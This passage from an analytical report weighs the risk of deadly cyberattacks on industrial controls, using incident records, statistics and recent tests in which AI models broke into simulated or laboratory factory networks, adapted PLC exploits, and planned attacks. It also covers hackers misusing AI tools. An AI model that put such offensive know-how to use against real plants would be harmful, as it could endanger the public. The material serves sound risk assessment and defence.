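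These attacks disrupted services and business, but none is publicly confirmed to have killed anyone. Iran may have lacked the skill to do worse, or it may have wanted to avoid a heavier American response. Its leaders had reason to want revenge, so the year's events are better evidence against the warnings than another year of peace would have been.

### Volt Typhoon

What China would do in a war with the United States is untested, but the country seems to be preparing for one. Microsoft publicly identified the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In February 2024, American and allied agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

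The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were prepositioning, meaning that they wanted to be able to move from IT networks into OT and disrupt it during a crisis or war. Many of the organizations had little worth stealing, and the hackers' behavior didn't resemble normal espionage. China denies involvement.

People who warn of deadly attacks see in Volt Typhoon the motive that skeptics say is missing. If China invaded Taiwan, cutting off power, water or communications in the United States could delay American forces and make the public less willing to fight. China would then fit Gartzke's exception for a power ready to face the American military directly. The hackers stayed in the systems of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. Dragos reported that they had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, the sort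 of knowledge an attacker needs to do more than break in.

Skeptics can point out that China has had this access for years without using it to destroy anything, as they would expect if a government saw such an attack as useful only alongside a war. Most of the known break-ins were also in IT networks, so the hackers would still have had to get control of equipment and learn how it behaved. Delaying troops or discouraging the public does not require mass deaths. Killing many Americans might instead increase public support for war, as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did in 1941.

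The skeptics seem to be right about peacetime, and probably right that China would rather disrupt American infrastructure than blow up a chemical plant. But a wartime attack that cut off power or water to several large cities during a heat wave could kill more than 50 people, even if Chinese planners wanted only to delay ships.

Volt Typhoon also suggests that a capability can remain useful after it is revealed. Discovery did set the hackers back, since the FBI removed their malware from hundreds of American routers. But in April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials, at a secret meeting the previous December, had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American officials present took this as a warning. Such a warning can work even after some of the intrusions have been discovered, as long as the United States can't be sure it has found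 the rest.

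## How much does a record without a catastrophe prove?

The skeptics' best argument is that people have predicted a catastrophe since 1991 and it hasn't happened. Thirty-five years without a mass-casualty industrial cyberattack is good evidence that one has not been likely in a typical year. But that record is too short to distinguish a yearly chance of one in 50 from one in 5,000, and it is weak evidence about next year if attackers, plants or tools are changing quickly.

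### Thirty-five quiet years

Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. The drug may be safe, or the trial may have been too small to reveal a rare harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three, a shortcut that regulators expect researchers to use. If something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. A drug that harmed none of 1,500 patients might harm as many as one in 500.

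The 3 comes from a 5% cutoff for what counts as plausible. If an attack has a chance p of happening in any year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Counting from Winn Schwartau's first warning in 1991, the limit is 3/35, or about 9% a year. But 1991 is a generous starting point, since far fewer plants had connected their controls to other networks. Counting from 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet and proved that malware had wrecked machinery, leaves only 16 years and a limit of about 19%. (The shortcut runs slightly high for so few years. The exact figure is 17%.)

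These are upper limits, not estimates, and much lower rates fit the record better.

| True chance per year | Chance of 35 quiet years | Chance of 16 quiet years | Chance of an attack in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 98% | 1% |
| 1% | 70% | 85% | 10% |
| 5% | 17% | 44% | 40% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 3% | 89% |

If the true chance of a catastrophe had been 1% a year all along, 35 years without one would still have been the most likely outcome. The record therefore doesn't rule out a 1% annual risk, which is serious for an event this bad.

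The record counts much more strongly against a high annual chance of catastrophe than against a low one. Thirty-five years without a catastrophe are about 28 times as probable if the annual chance is 1% as if it is 10%, so anyone who believed the higher figure should have largely given it up. They are only 1.4 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, so the record hardly helps in choosing between those two.

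A formula by the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single best guess of 1/37, or 2.7%, for the chance of a catastrophe each year. But it starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, including 50% and 90%, an assumption few people on either side would accept.

### Counting attacks instead of years

The same rule works with attacks instead of years. Ginter and colleagues counted 201 attacks with physical consequences from 2023 to 2025, and none caused mass casualties. The upper limit is 3/201, so the chance that any one such attack causes mass casualties is probably below 1.5%.

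A limit of 1.5% per attack is a weaker result than 9% a year, although it sounds more reassuring. There were about 67 attacks a year, so a 1.5% chance per attack would mean about one catastrophe a year. Three years without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate lower than that, however many attacks there were.

The bigger problem is that most of the 201 attackers weren't trying to damage anything. Ginter and colleagues note that governments and hacktivists, unlike many ransomware criminals, deliberately try to cause physical effects. A ransomware attack on a carmaker's office shouldn't count as a failed attempt to blow something up. Counting only the relevant attacks leaves a smaller sample, which raises the limit sharply.

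| Attacks counted | Number | Highest plausible chance of mass casualties per attack |
|---|---|---|
| All with physical consequences, 2023–2025 | 201 | 1.5% |
| By governments and hacktivists, 2024–2025 | 21 | 13% |
| By governments alone, 2024–2025 | 9 | 28% |
| Probable attempts to break equipment or release material, since 2000 | About 6 | 39% |
| Known attempts to kill many people | 0, or 1 if Triton was one | No useful limit |

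(The table uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too high for small numbers.)

The division between governments and hacktivists comes from Dale Peterson, a specialist in industrial security. A limit of 28% means that nine attacks are too few to rule out that 28% of government attacks are dangerous. It isn't an estimate of the actual rate.

Even the nine include cases that could hardly have hurt a bystander, such as the American operation against Iran's air defenses. The row of six depends on judgment. It includes the Maroochy sewage attack, Stuxnet, Triton, the Iranian steelworks, the Polish energy sites and the supermarket refrigerators, but leaves out the German steelworks because nobody knows what the attackers there wanted.

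The last row matters most. As far as the public record shows, hardly anyone has tried to kill people through industrial controls, although skeptics sometimes talk as if attackers had spent 35 years trying and failing. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore evidence that attempts are rare, which fits the skeptics' argument about motive, but it provides almost no evidence of how often a serious attempt would succeed.

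A count of attacks with physical consequences also leaves out most failed attacks, such as the Polish one. To learn how well plants withstand deliberate sabotage, researchers would need to count every attempt that the plants' defenses stopped, but victims rarely publish those.

Ginter and colleagues add that past attacks probably understate what governments can do. An expensive tool loses its value once defenders have seen it, so a sensible government uses the cheapest one that will do the job and keeps the rest in reserve. This is plausible, and Stuxnet was more advanced than most of what followed. But outsiders can't check how much governments hold in reserve, and the same argument could be made if they held very little.

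### Could a deadly attack pass for an accident?

All these calculations assume that someone would have noticed a catastrophe caused by a cyberattack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from only 10% of residents would be much weaker evidence.

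The control-system specialist Joe Weiss thinks industry is closer to the 10%. In Control Global's *It may not be possible to recognize a “Cyber Pearl Harbor”* (2021), he contrasts a cyberattack with a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else. He concedes that the physical effects of a control system attack usually can't be hidden, because a pipe breaks or the lights go out. But it is hard to find out whether electronic communications played a part and, if so, whether anyone meant harm. Many sensors and other field devices keep no record that would help, and few plant engineers are trained to suspect an attack.

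Weiss's best example is Stuxnet. He writes that for more than a year the Iranians could hear their centrifuges "screaming" and did not consider a cyberattack, and that people first blamed the failures on a design flaw. Engineers at the Saudi plant also took Triton's first shutdown for a malfunction.

Neither attack killed anyone, though, and people investigate harder after deaths. Stuxnet broke machines in a plant closed to ordinary accident investigators. When an explosion kills dozens of people in an open society, safety investigators, police, insurers and the victims' lawyers all look for the cause, and some of them stand to gain or lose money depending on what it is. Investigators of the 1999 Bellingham pipeline fire looked closely enough to find changes to a database on the control computers. An inquiry that thorough would have a good chance of finding an intruder, although an explosion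 may destroy the evidence and a government may suppress it.

In *Lights Out*, Tom Johansmeyer (2025) gives a different reason for doubting that important attacks are missing from the record. He reviewed 873 cyber operations from 2005 to 2023 in a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and found only eight that had sabotaged energy infrastructure or destroyed its data. He suggests that any unrecorded attacks may have had limited effects. This is reasonable for attacks that victims recognized and kept quiet about, but it doesn't address Weiss's concern that a disaster caused by a cyberattack could be recorded as an accident.

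The rule of three can show how much missed attacks matter. If investigators would recognize only half of all mass-casualty attacks, 35 years without a recognized one are equivalent to 17.5 years of perfect detection, and the limit rises from 9% to 17%. If they would recognize nine in ten, the limit hardly changes. It would rise much further than 17% only if they missed the great majority of attacks.

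Weiss also gives examples of the opposite mistake, in which an accident is blamed on an attacker. When the USS Maine exploded in 1898, American newspapers blamed Spain, and the two countries went to war. Later studies pointed to a fire in the ship's coal bunker. In the same passage, Weiss seems to list the Chinese high-speed rail crash as an accident that China wrongly blamed on foreigners, though a year earlier he had called it a malicious cyberattack. His database of incidents isn't public, so nobody else can check how he classified them.

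### Is the danger changing?

A drug trial gives useful results because the drug stays the same, whereas industrial plants and the people attacking them have changed. In 1991, plants had fewer network connections and attackers had less practice. If the danger has been rising, most of the years without a catastrophe come from a safer period and should count for less as evidence about today's risk.

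If the yearly danger has doubled every five years, 35 years without a catastrophe provide only as much information as about eight years at today's level, and the upper limit on today's rate is about 39%. If better defenses have instead halved the danger every five years, the same record gives a limit of about 0.35%, which is lower by a factor of more than 100. The assumed trend therefore affects the limit far more than whether the count starts with Schwartau or Stuxnet.

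People who warn of disaster can accept the whole record and still say that things are different now. Some expect AI to lead to many more attempted attacks. The claim that things have changed could be true, but it needs its own evidence, because otherwise no number of years without a catastrophe could count against a warning.

The record is still evidence even if the danger has been growing. If the chance of a mass-casualty cyberattack had been 1% a year in 1991 and had doubled every five years, we would expect eight or nine such attacks by now. So if the danger has grown that fast, it was probably well below 1% a year when the warnings began.

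Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 "cyber catastrophes" from 1998 to 2024, each of which harmed many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Fourteen had happened by the end of 2004, and they account for 82% of the losses. He thinks growing maturity has made computer networks safer. But his earlier article *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* pointed out that four of the events came after May 2023, and that they seemed to be getting smaller and more frequent. The direction of the trend depends on the starting date, even with 24 events, and nobody can measure a trend in mass-casualty attacks because there have been none.

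### Small losses, large losses and insurers

Frequent small events can be a poor guide to the worst one. A survey of 1,000 people in a city gives a good idea of how tall its tallest resident might be but a very poor idea of how rich its richest is, because one person can own more than all the others together. Statisticians say that wealth has a heavy tail.

Johansmeyer's losses have one too. His final estimates total about $356 billion, and two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for 41% of that. At the end of 2002, the worst event on his list had cost about $40 billion. An analyst who treated that as a ceiling would have underestimated SoBig, which cost $73 billion the next year, by almost half.

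Industrial accidents also vary widely in severity, as Texas City and Bhopal show. A few hundred cyberattacks that stopped production for a week are therefore weak evidence of the worst an attack could do, although what a plant stores and how many people live nearby set an upper limit.

Johansmeyer argues that economies can absorb cyber catastrophes and should put more effort into recovering quickly, because 27 years of losses from them only slightly exceed the losses from natural disasters in 2024 alone. He acknowledges that many of his sources are popular articles that copy one another. For the Chernobyl computer virus of 1998, he had only a range from $250 million to "several billion", picked $1 billion, and called the method "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". He reasonably replies that such sources tend to exaggerate, and that the total is manageable even so.

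His conclusion has almost no bearing on whether hackers could blow up a refinery. He leaves out attacks on a single organization, however expensive, so he would not count the destruction of one plant even if it killed 500 people. One of the 24 events, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, was caused by a faulty software update, not an attack. Johansmeyer also has a professional interest in the subject. In *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), he describes himself as a reinsurance broker who does some cyber business, and says that exaggerated fear of cyber war keeps capital out of cyber insurance. Companies that sell security equipment have the opposite interest, because fear of attacks helps them sell it.

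Lloyd's, the London insurance market, looked beyond past losses in *Business Blackout* (2015), a scenario developed with Cambridge researchers in which a cyberattack hits the American power grid. The attack damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Power returns to half the area within three days but takes two weeks to reach some places. The American economy loses $243 billion over five years, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and presented it as a stress test rather than a prediction.

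Johansmeyer finds the cost of the Lloyd's scenario hard to believe. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, so he asks how doubling the number of people could multiply the loss by more than 24. Part of the answer is that the average person in the scenario loses power for almost four days, about three times as long as in his account of 2003. Twice as many people losing power for three times as long would suggest a loss of about $60 billion, close to the $61 billion that Lloyd's estimates in direct losses to businesses and households. His objection is much stronger against the other $180 billion or so, which comes from a model of how the shock would spread through the economy.

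Lloyd's also judged the scenario to be within the one-in-200-year level of disaster that insurers must be able to survive. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) estimates how severe a one-in-200-year power cut would be from 1,102 American outages between 2002 and 2014. The largest ones it lists came from storms, fires, fuel shortages and equipment failures. Such data can be used to estimate how severe blackouts get, but not how often hackers will cause them, so Lloyd's judgement doesn't mean that such an attack has a 0.5% chance of happening each year.

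Some of the data are also plainly wrong. The list includes a thunderstorm in July 2012 that supposedly cut off 153 million customers in a region with fewer than 93 million people. Someone probably entered a figure in the wrong units. An error like this would have a limited effect on most averages, but it could greatly affect estimates of extreme events, which depend heavily on the few largest entries.

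In 2023 Lloyd's published a larger scenario, in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. The harm is economic, and no industrial process fails. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* likewise sets out a way to estimate losses from ransomware outbreaks and computer failures that spread across industries.

None of these histories and scenarios gives a death toll. Johansmeyer measures losses in dollars. Lloyd's expects deaths in nursing homes, in road accidents and from hospital generator failures, and describes a chemical leak that makes 10,000 people ill, but gives no total for deaths. It leaves injury claims out of its insurance estimate because it doesn't expect them to make up much of the total. It also leaves out industrial accidents, though it acknowledges a significant chance of a serious one.

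That choice makes sense for an insurer, but it hides the part of the scenario most relevant to mass casualties. An outage affecting 93 million people would kill about 300 at the death rate of Spain's 2025 blackout, and about 1,000 at the rate of New York's in 2003. Both blackouts were shorter than the one in the Lloyd's scenario. If such an attack is possible, it would almost certainly cause mass casualties, mostly through lost services rather than burning generators.

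### Evidence that would change minds

A year without a mass-casualty attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks that yearly chances of 1% and 10% are equally plausible. One more year without an attack should raise their confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to 52%, whereas a single attack should raise their confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to 91%.

Evidence of the risk could emerge without a disaster. A skeptic should become more worried if investigators confirmed that intruders had worked out how a hazardous plant behaved, disabled its safety system and released something dangerous, even if nobody was hurt. That would be much stronger evidence than another hundred factory stoppages. The instructions intended for the Saudi safety controllers would also be evidence if they were found and proved to be designed to cause an explosion, because they would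 show that the attackers had both the intent and the knowledge that skeptics doubt.

People who expect a catastrophe should worry slightly less if capable attackers tried to wreck a hazardous plant and its mechanical safeguards stopped them, and much less if that happened a dozen times. An attack that failed because of a programming mistake, as Triton did, should reassure them far less. Inspectors could provide evidence without an attack by checking how many of the most dangerous sites have safeguards that no computer can disable.

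Independent specialists could also test Weiss's claim by re-examining the surviving control-system data from a random sample of past fatal explosions. If they found even one intruder whom the original investigators had missed, the 35 years without a known catastrophe would be much weaker evidence. If they examined 60 well-preserved cases and found none, the rule of three would put the share of hidden attacks among similar accidents at no more than about 5%.

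## What can AI systems do against industrial controls today?

In tests published in 2026, AI models completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, broke into a laboratory copy of a factory, moved a robot arm and disabled a PLC. Hackers also use AI in real attacks, but in the best-documented cases they stole data or looked for a way into industrial systems. None of the tests used an industrial process that could have hurt many people, and companies that sell cybersecurity ran most of them.

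### Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sells no security products but relies on AI companies for early access to their models. It has built two cyber ranges, which are mock networks for trying out attacks safely. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes the other, Cooling Tower, as a simulation of an industrial control system.

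Models from early 2026 completed few of Cooling Tower's steps. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the IT parts of the range, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

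AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can finish the range, but the sample is too small to show how reliably. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. In a real plant, though, a failed attempt might alert the owner and end the attack.

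The ranges are also easier to attack than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders or defensive software, and isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A simulation also can't show for certain what would happen to real pipes and vessels, because it includes only the physical behavior its builders put into it.

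In other ways, the test probably understates what AI can do now. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and it expects models would do better with more. The result is also from May, and models have been improving quickly.

AISI measures that improvement with a separate set of hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold per year.

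Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than the February trend predicted. The longest task in the set would take an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the set is too easy to show the model's limits. A model could improve at these ordinary hacking tasks without learning anything about pumps or reactors. But Mythos Preview initially failed Cooling Tower in its IT sections, so better ordinary hacking would help with industrial targets too.

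Who can use such a model also matters. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it has much less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and a later evaluation found a smaller gap. If a lag of six to ten months applied to Cooling Tower, an open-weight model could first complete it between November 2026 and March 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

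### A robot arm in Virginia

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, told frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to attack a network of real equipment that stood in for a factory. The firm built the isolated network in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including working controllers, the software operators use to monitor and command a plant, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. Pogorelec (2026) describes the test in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

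The models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. Booz Allen had given them the boundaries of the network but no program code, engineering documents or guidance about industrial equipment. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the zone containing the controls in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control and moved it.

In a result more relevant to dangerous processes, one model gained enough access to send commands to every programmable controller it had identified and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Stuxnet's makers used the same combination against the Iranian centrifuges. At the heated tank, it would let an attacker turn up the heat while the display showed a normal temperature, although the attacker would still have to get past the SIS and the relief valve.

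The eight out of eight isn't comparable with the three in ten for Cooling Tower, because it counts objectives rather than attempts. Firewalls, barriers between parts of the network and security software slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. One controller initially rejected a command to stop. In one run, a setting on the equipment itself prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. This slightly supports the engineer Wyman's advice to have some safeguards that work independently of the network.

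The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before taking any physical action, so the test did not show an AI system moving machinery entirely on its own. But a real attacker could approve those actions in advance, so the rule doesn't make the result much more reassuring.

A bigger limitation is that the models were attacking a robot arm, which can kill a worker standing next to it but not 50 people. To move the arm, a model needed access and control of equipment, the first two of the six conditions for a mass-casualty attack. It did not need to work out how to make a chemical process dangerous or get past a mechanical safeguard.

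The models mostly did things a skilled engineer could have done. Pogorelec thinks the main change is speed, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the firm's services and says the firm has done more than 500 industrial security assessments. In September, Booz Allen (2026) announced a product that defends against autonomous AI alongside a report on the threat it poses. For that report, the firm tested 18 American and Chinese models and found that a leading one could break into a network and take full control of it without human guidance.

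Booz Allen's September finding goes further than AISI's because AISI gave its models access at the start. Booz Allen sells defenses, so it has a reason to publish its most frightening results and to choose a testbed that produces them. Still, AISI had already found that a model could get through a simulated industrial network, so Booz Allen's result isn't surprising.

### Cheap attacks on single devices

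Other companies tested AI on individual devices. An exploit (a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw) written for one PLC often has to be adapted before it works on a different model. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt one. Kovacs (2026), in *Experiment*, reports that the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the PLC unusable.

Almost any criminal or hacktivist could afford this. But this kind of exploit is supposed to let an attacker run instructions on the device, and the PLC no longer worked, so it couldn't run any. That would not have let an attacker control the heated tank unnoticed, though it might have satisfied one who only wanted to stop production.

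The result also shows why attackers need equipment to practice on. Forescout could ruin a PLC in its own laboratory without serious consequences, but an intruder who ruined one in a plant would probably reveal the attack. AI may have made the programming easier, but in this case it did not remove the need for testing.

Press coverage in early September varied in tone. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, emphasized that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, wrote that the development was very bad news for critical infrastructure but that the situation was "not disastrous just yet".

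The French supermarket attacks prompted a similar test in October. The security company Claroty had previously discovered three flaws in a type of refrigeration controller. It tested how quickly and cheaply an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task, could find the same flaws with limited resources. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) reports that the agent went from the controller's firmware to "root", or complete control of the device's software, in 30 minutes.

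Half an hour is very fast, but finding a flaw again is easier than discovering it. Claroty already knew the flaws existed and had published its own research on them. The test is therefore better evidence that AI can quickly repeat known work than that it can find new weaknesses. It also doesn't show that the attackers in France used AI, and Zaltzman writes that nobody has confirmed how they got in.

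Repeating known work can still be dangerous because plants install updates slowly, so attackers may be able to use a published flaw for months or years. An attacker who can turn the public description into a working exploit in an afternoon has more of that time to use it.

### Contests and attack plans

AI agents were doing well at industrial hacking puzzles before 2026. In 2025, Dragos ran a contest with problems set in simulated industrial environments, including energy and water systems. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that Alias's own AI agent finished in the top ten. Contest organizers make sure that each puzzle has a solution, but an intruder in a real plant may have no way to do what they want.

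Frenos, another security company, ran far more attempts than AISI, but the models only planned attacks and did not carry them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes nearly 17,000 tests of ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan for an attack on an industrial system. Frenos gave the models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular goal.

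| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models averaged about 250 attempts each, so chance can't explain differences this large. Oddly, though, three models that Frenos considered among the most advanced did worse than a foreign model that anyone can download. Some models may have refused to plan an attack, which would lower their scores even if they were able to plan one. Frenos did not disclose the models' names, so outsiders can't easily check this or repeat the test.

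The models did not carry out any of the plans. A written plan might not anticipate problems like the controller that would not stop in Booz Allen's laboratory or the PLC that Forescout ruined. Frenos also gave the models information that a real attacker would first have to collect. Green and colleagues found in their experiment with water tanks that such information tends to be spread across several sources.

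The scores could also be too low. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used fairly simple software to guide the models and that a more capable version might have helped the models. He also argued that an AI system inside an industrial network could study it patiently, without needing to eat or sleep. This is plausible and would help with the long second stage of an industrial attack, but the test didn't measure it because the models wrote plans from information supplied in advance.

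Frenos, like Booz Allen, has an interest in persuading companies that they are in danger, but its figures are still useful for showing how widely models differ. Success rates in this test ranged from about 5% to 90%, so anyone who says that "AI" can or can't plan an industrial attack needs to say which model they mean.

### What hackers have done with AI

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the bureau as saying the campaigns targeted "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement".

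The American government's term "critical infrastructure" covers 16 sectors of the economy and public life, not just power stations and waterworks. Stealing a police database would count as an attack on critical infrastructure, even if it affected no pump or valve. According to Skinner, the FBI said that AI was making it easier to break into computers and steal sensitive data. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

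The warning centered on ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that security specialists can use to test a network by attacking it. ARTEX came out in July, and hackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which draws on The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Such tools automate the work from exploring a network to stealing its data, but people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

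ARTEX disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on October 8, with little apparent effect. A search of internet data from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible to outsiders, and 90% of them first appeared after October 8. The figure counts installations, not attacks, and some belong to researchers and professional testers. The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been.

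*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organizations to contain intrusions automatically and require a person to approve payments. Automatic containment makes sense against an attacker who moves faster than people can respond. The advice about payments suggests that the FBI was also worried about fraud, which is very different from sabotage.

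CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. "Numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred, and a victim such as a water utility may have lost only office files, with no effect on its industrial controls.

A case in Mexico came closer to industrial equipment. In May 2026, Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organizations. Pogorelec writes that the AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to OT. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. It concluded that the AI had reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but had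 not invented a new exploit.

The Mexican case is evidence that AI can recognize an industrial target inside a large government network, so an intruder who knows nothing about waterworks could find such a target with AI's help. Reaching the pumps from there would have been a separate task, and Dragos's findings don't show whether the AI could have done it.

*Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) covers an August advisory in which the NSA, CISA and others also linked AI to attacks on industrial controllers (PLCs). The advisory concerns physical equipment more directly than the FBI's warning about data theft. But hackers can target a PLC without getting control of it, so the warning doesn't establish that they changed how a physical process ran.

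Hackers may have used AI in other attacks without anyone knowing, including those on supermarket freezers and American water utilities in 2026. A plant's records may show which commands an intruder sent but not whether a person or an AI model wrote them. Public counts of AI-enabled attacks are therefore probably too low, though vague claims about AI could also lead people to attribute attacks to it when hackers used ordinary tools.

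### How far up the ladder?

The table gives the highest level of harm that each test or case reached.

| Test or case | What AI did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Completed a simulated industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts | None, because it was a simulation |
| Frenos | Wrote plans for attacks | None |
| Claroty | Found known flaws in refrigeration controllers again | None |
| Booz Allen | Took control of laboratory equipment and moved a robot arm | None, but probably disruption in a working factory |
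| Forescout | Helped to adapt an exploit that disabled a PLC | Physical damage to one device in a laboratory |
| Mexican government networks | Explored networks and identified a possible route to OT | Data theft at most |
| Campaigns in the FBI's warning | Helped hackers break in and steal data | Data theft |

The Forescout result is on a higher rung than Booz Allen's only because the ladder ranks results by harm, not skill. Ruining one PLC takes less skill than finding a way through a factory network and taking control of its machinery. The Forescout result's placement is also debatable, like that of the disabled control devices in Poland.

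In the real cases where AI's role is clearest, attackers have got only as far as stealing data. Attackers with no known help from AI have gone much further, wrecking centrifuges and cutting off power to cities. Neither the tests nor the real cases have reached the two highest rungs, where people die. The tests could not have done so, because the researchers used simulations and laboratory equipment, and Booz Allen's models needed permission to move anything. The test results therefore set a minimum for what AI can do to industrial controls, but they don't show how much harm it could help someone cause at a hazardous plant.

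## Which barriers would capable AI attackers remove?

AI has already made it cheaper and easier to attack industrial controls. It probably also helps attackers understand a plant and adapt one attack to many sites, although there is much less evidence for this. It can't hold a mechanical relief valve shut or increase the amount of toxic chemical in a tank. AI therefore helps attackers more with the early obstacles to a mass-casualty attack than with the last ones, which are physical.

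In the table, "shown" means the effect has appeared in real attacks or tests. "Argued" means there are good reasons to expect it but little direct evidence, and "speculative" means there is hardly any evidence either way.

| Barrier | Likely effect of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and cost | Much lower | Shown |
| Process comprehension | Lower, mostly for attackers who lack engineers | Argued, with a few early signs |
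| Difficulty of attacking many sites at once | Lower | Argued |
| Trade-off between speed, intensity and control | More speed, perhaps less control | Speed shown in laboratories, the rest argued |
| Fear of retaliation | Perhaps weaker | Speculative |
| Mechanical safeguards and the physics of the site | Almost none | Ways around them are speculative |

### Skill and cost

The August 2026 advisory from American agencies is the best evidence from real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that hackers were using AI to write scripts for getting into PLCs and for what they did afterward. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks explained in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that hackers might previously have had to obtain such a device or study its manuals. The experts Axios interviewed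 thought AI had cut the time and expertise hackers needed but had not fundamentally changed how they break in.

Some estimates exaggerate how much AI saves attackers. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said that working on an unusual target takes three dollars and three minutes, which is a figure of speech rather than a measurement. Forescout's experiment with a single PLC took hours and hundreds of dollars, which is still cheap compared with hiring a specialist.

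*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) predicted that using machine learning to model industrial processes would make good attackers better without helping weaker ones. Cary and Cebul were thinking of models that attackers train on data stolen from a plant, which only a skilled group could get. The prediction was partly wrong because they did not foresee a chatbot that explains a controller to a beginner.

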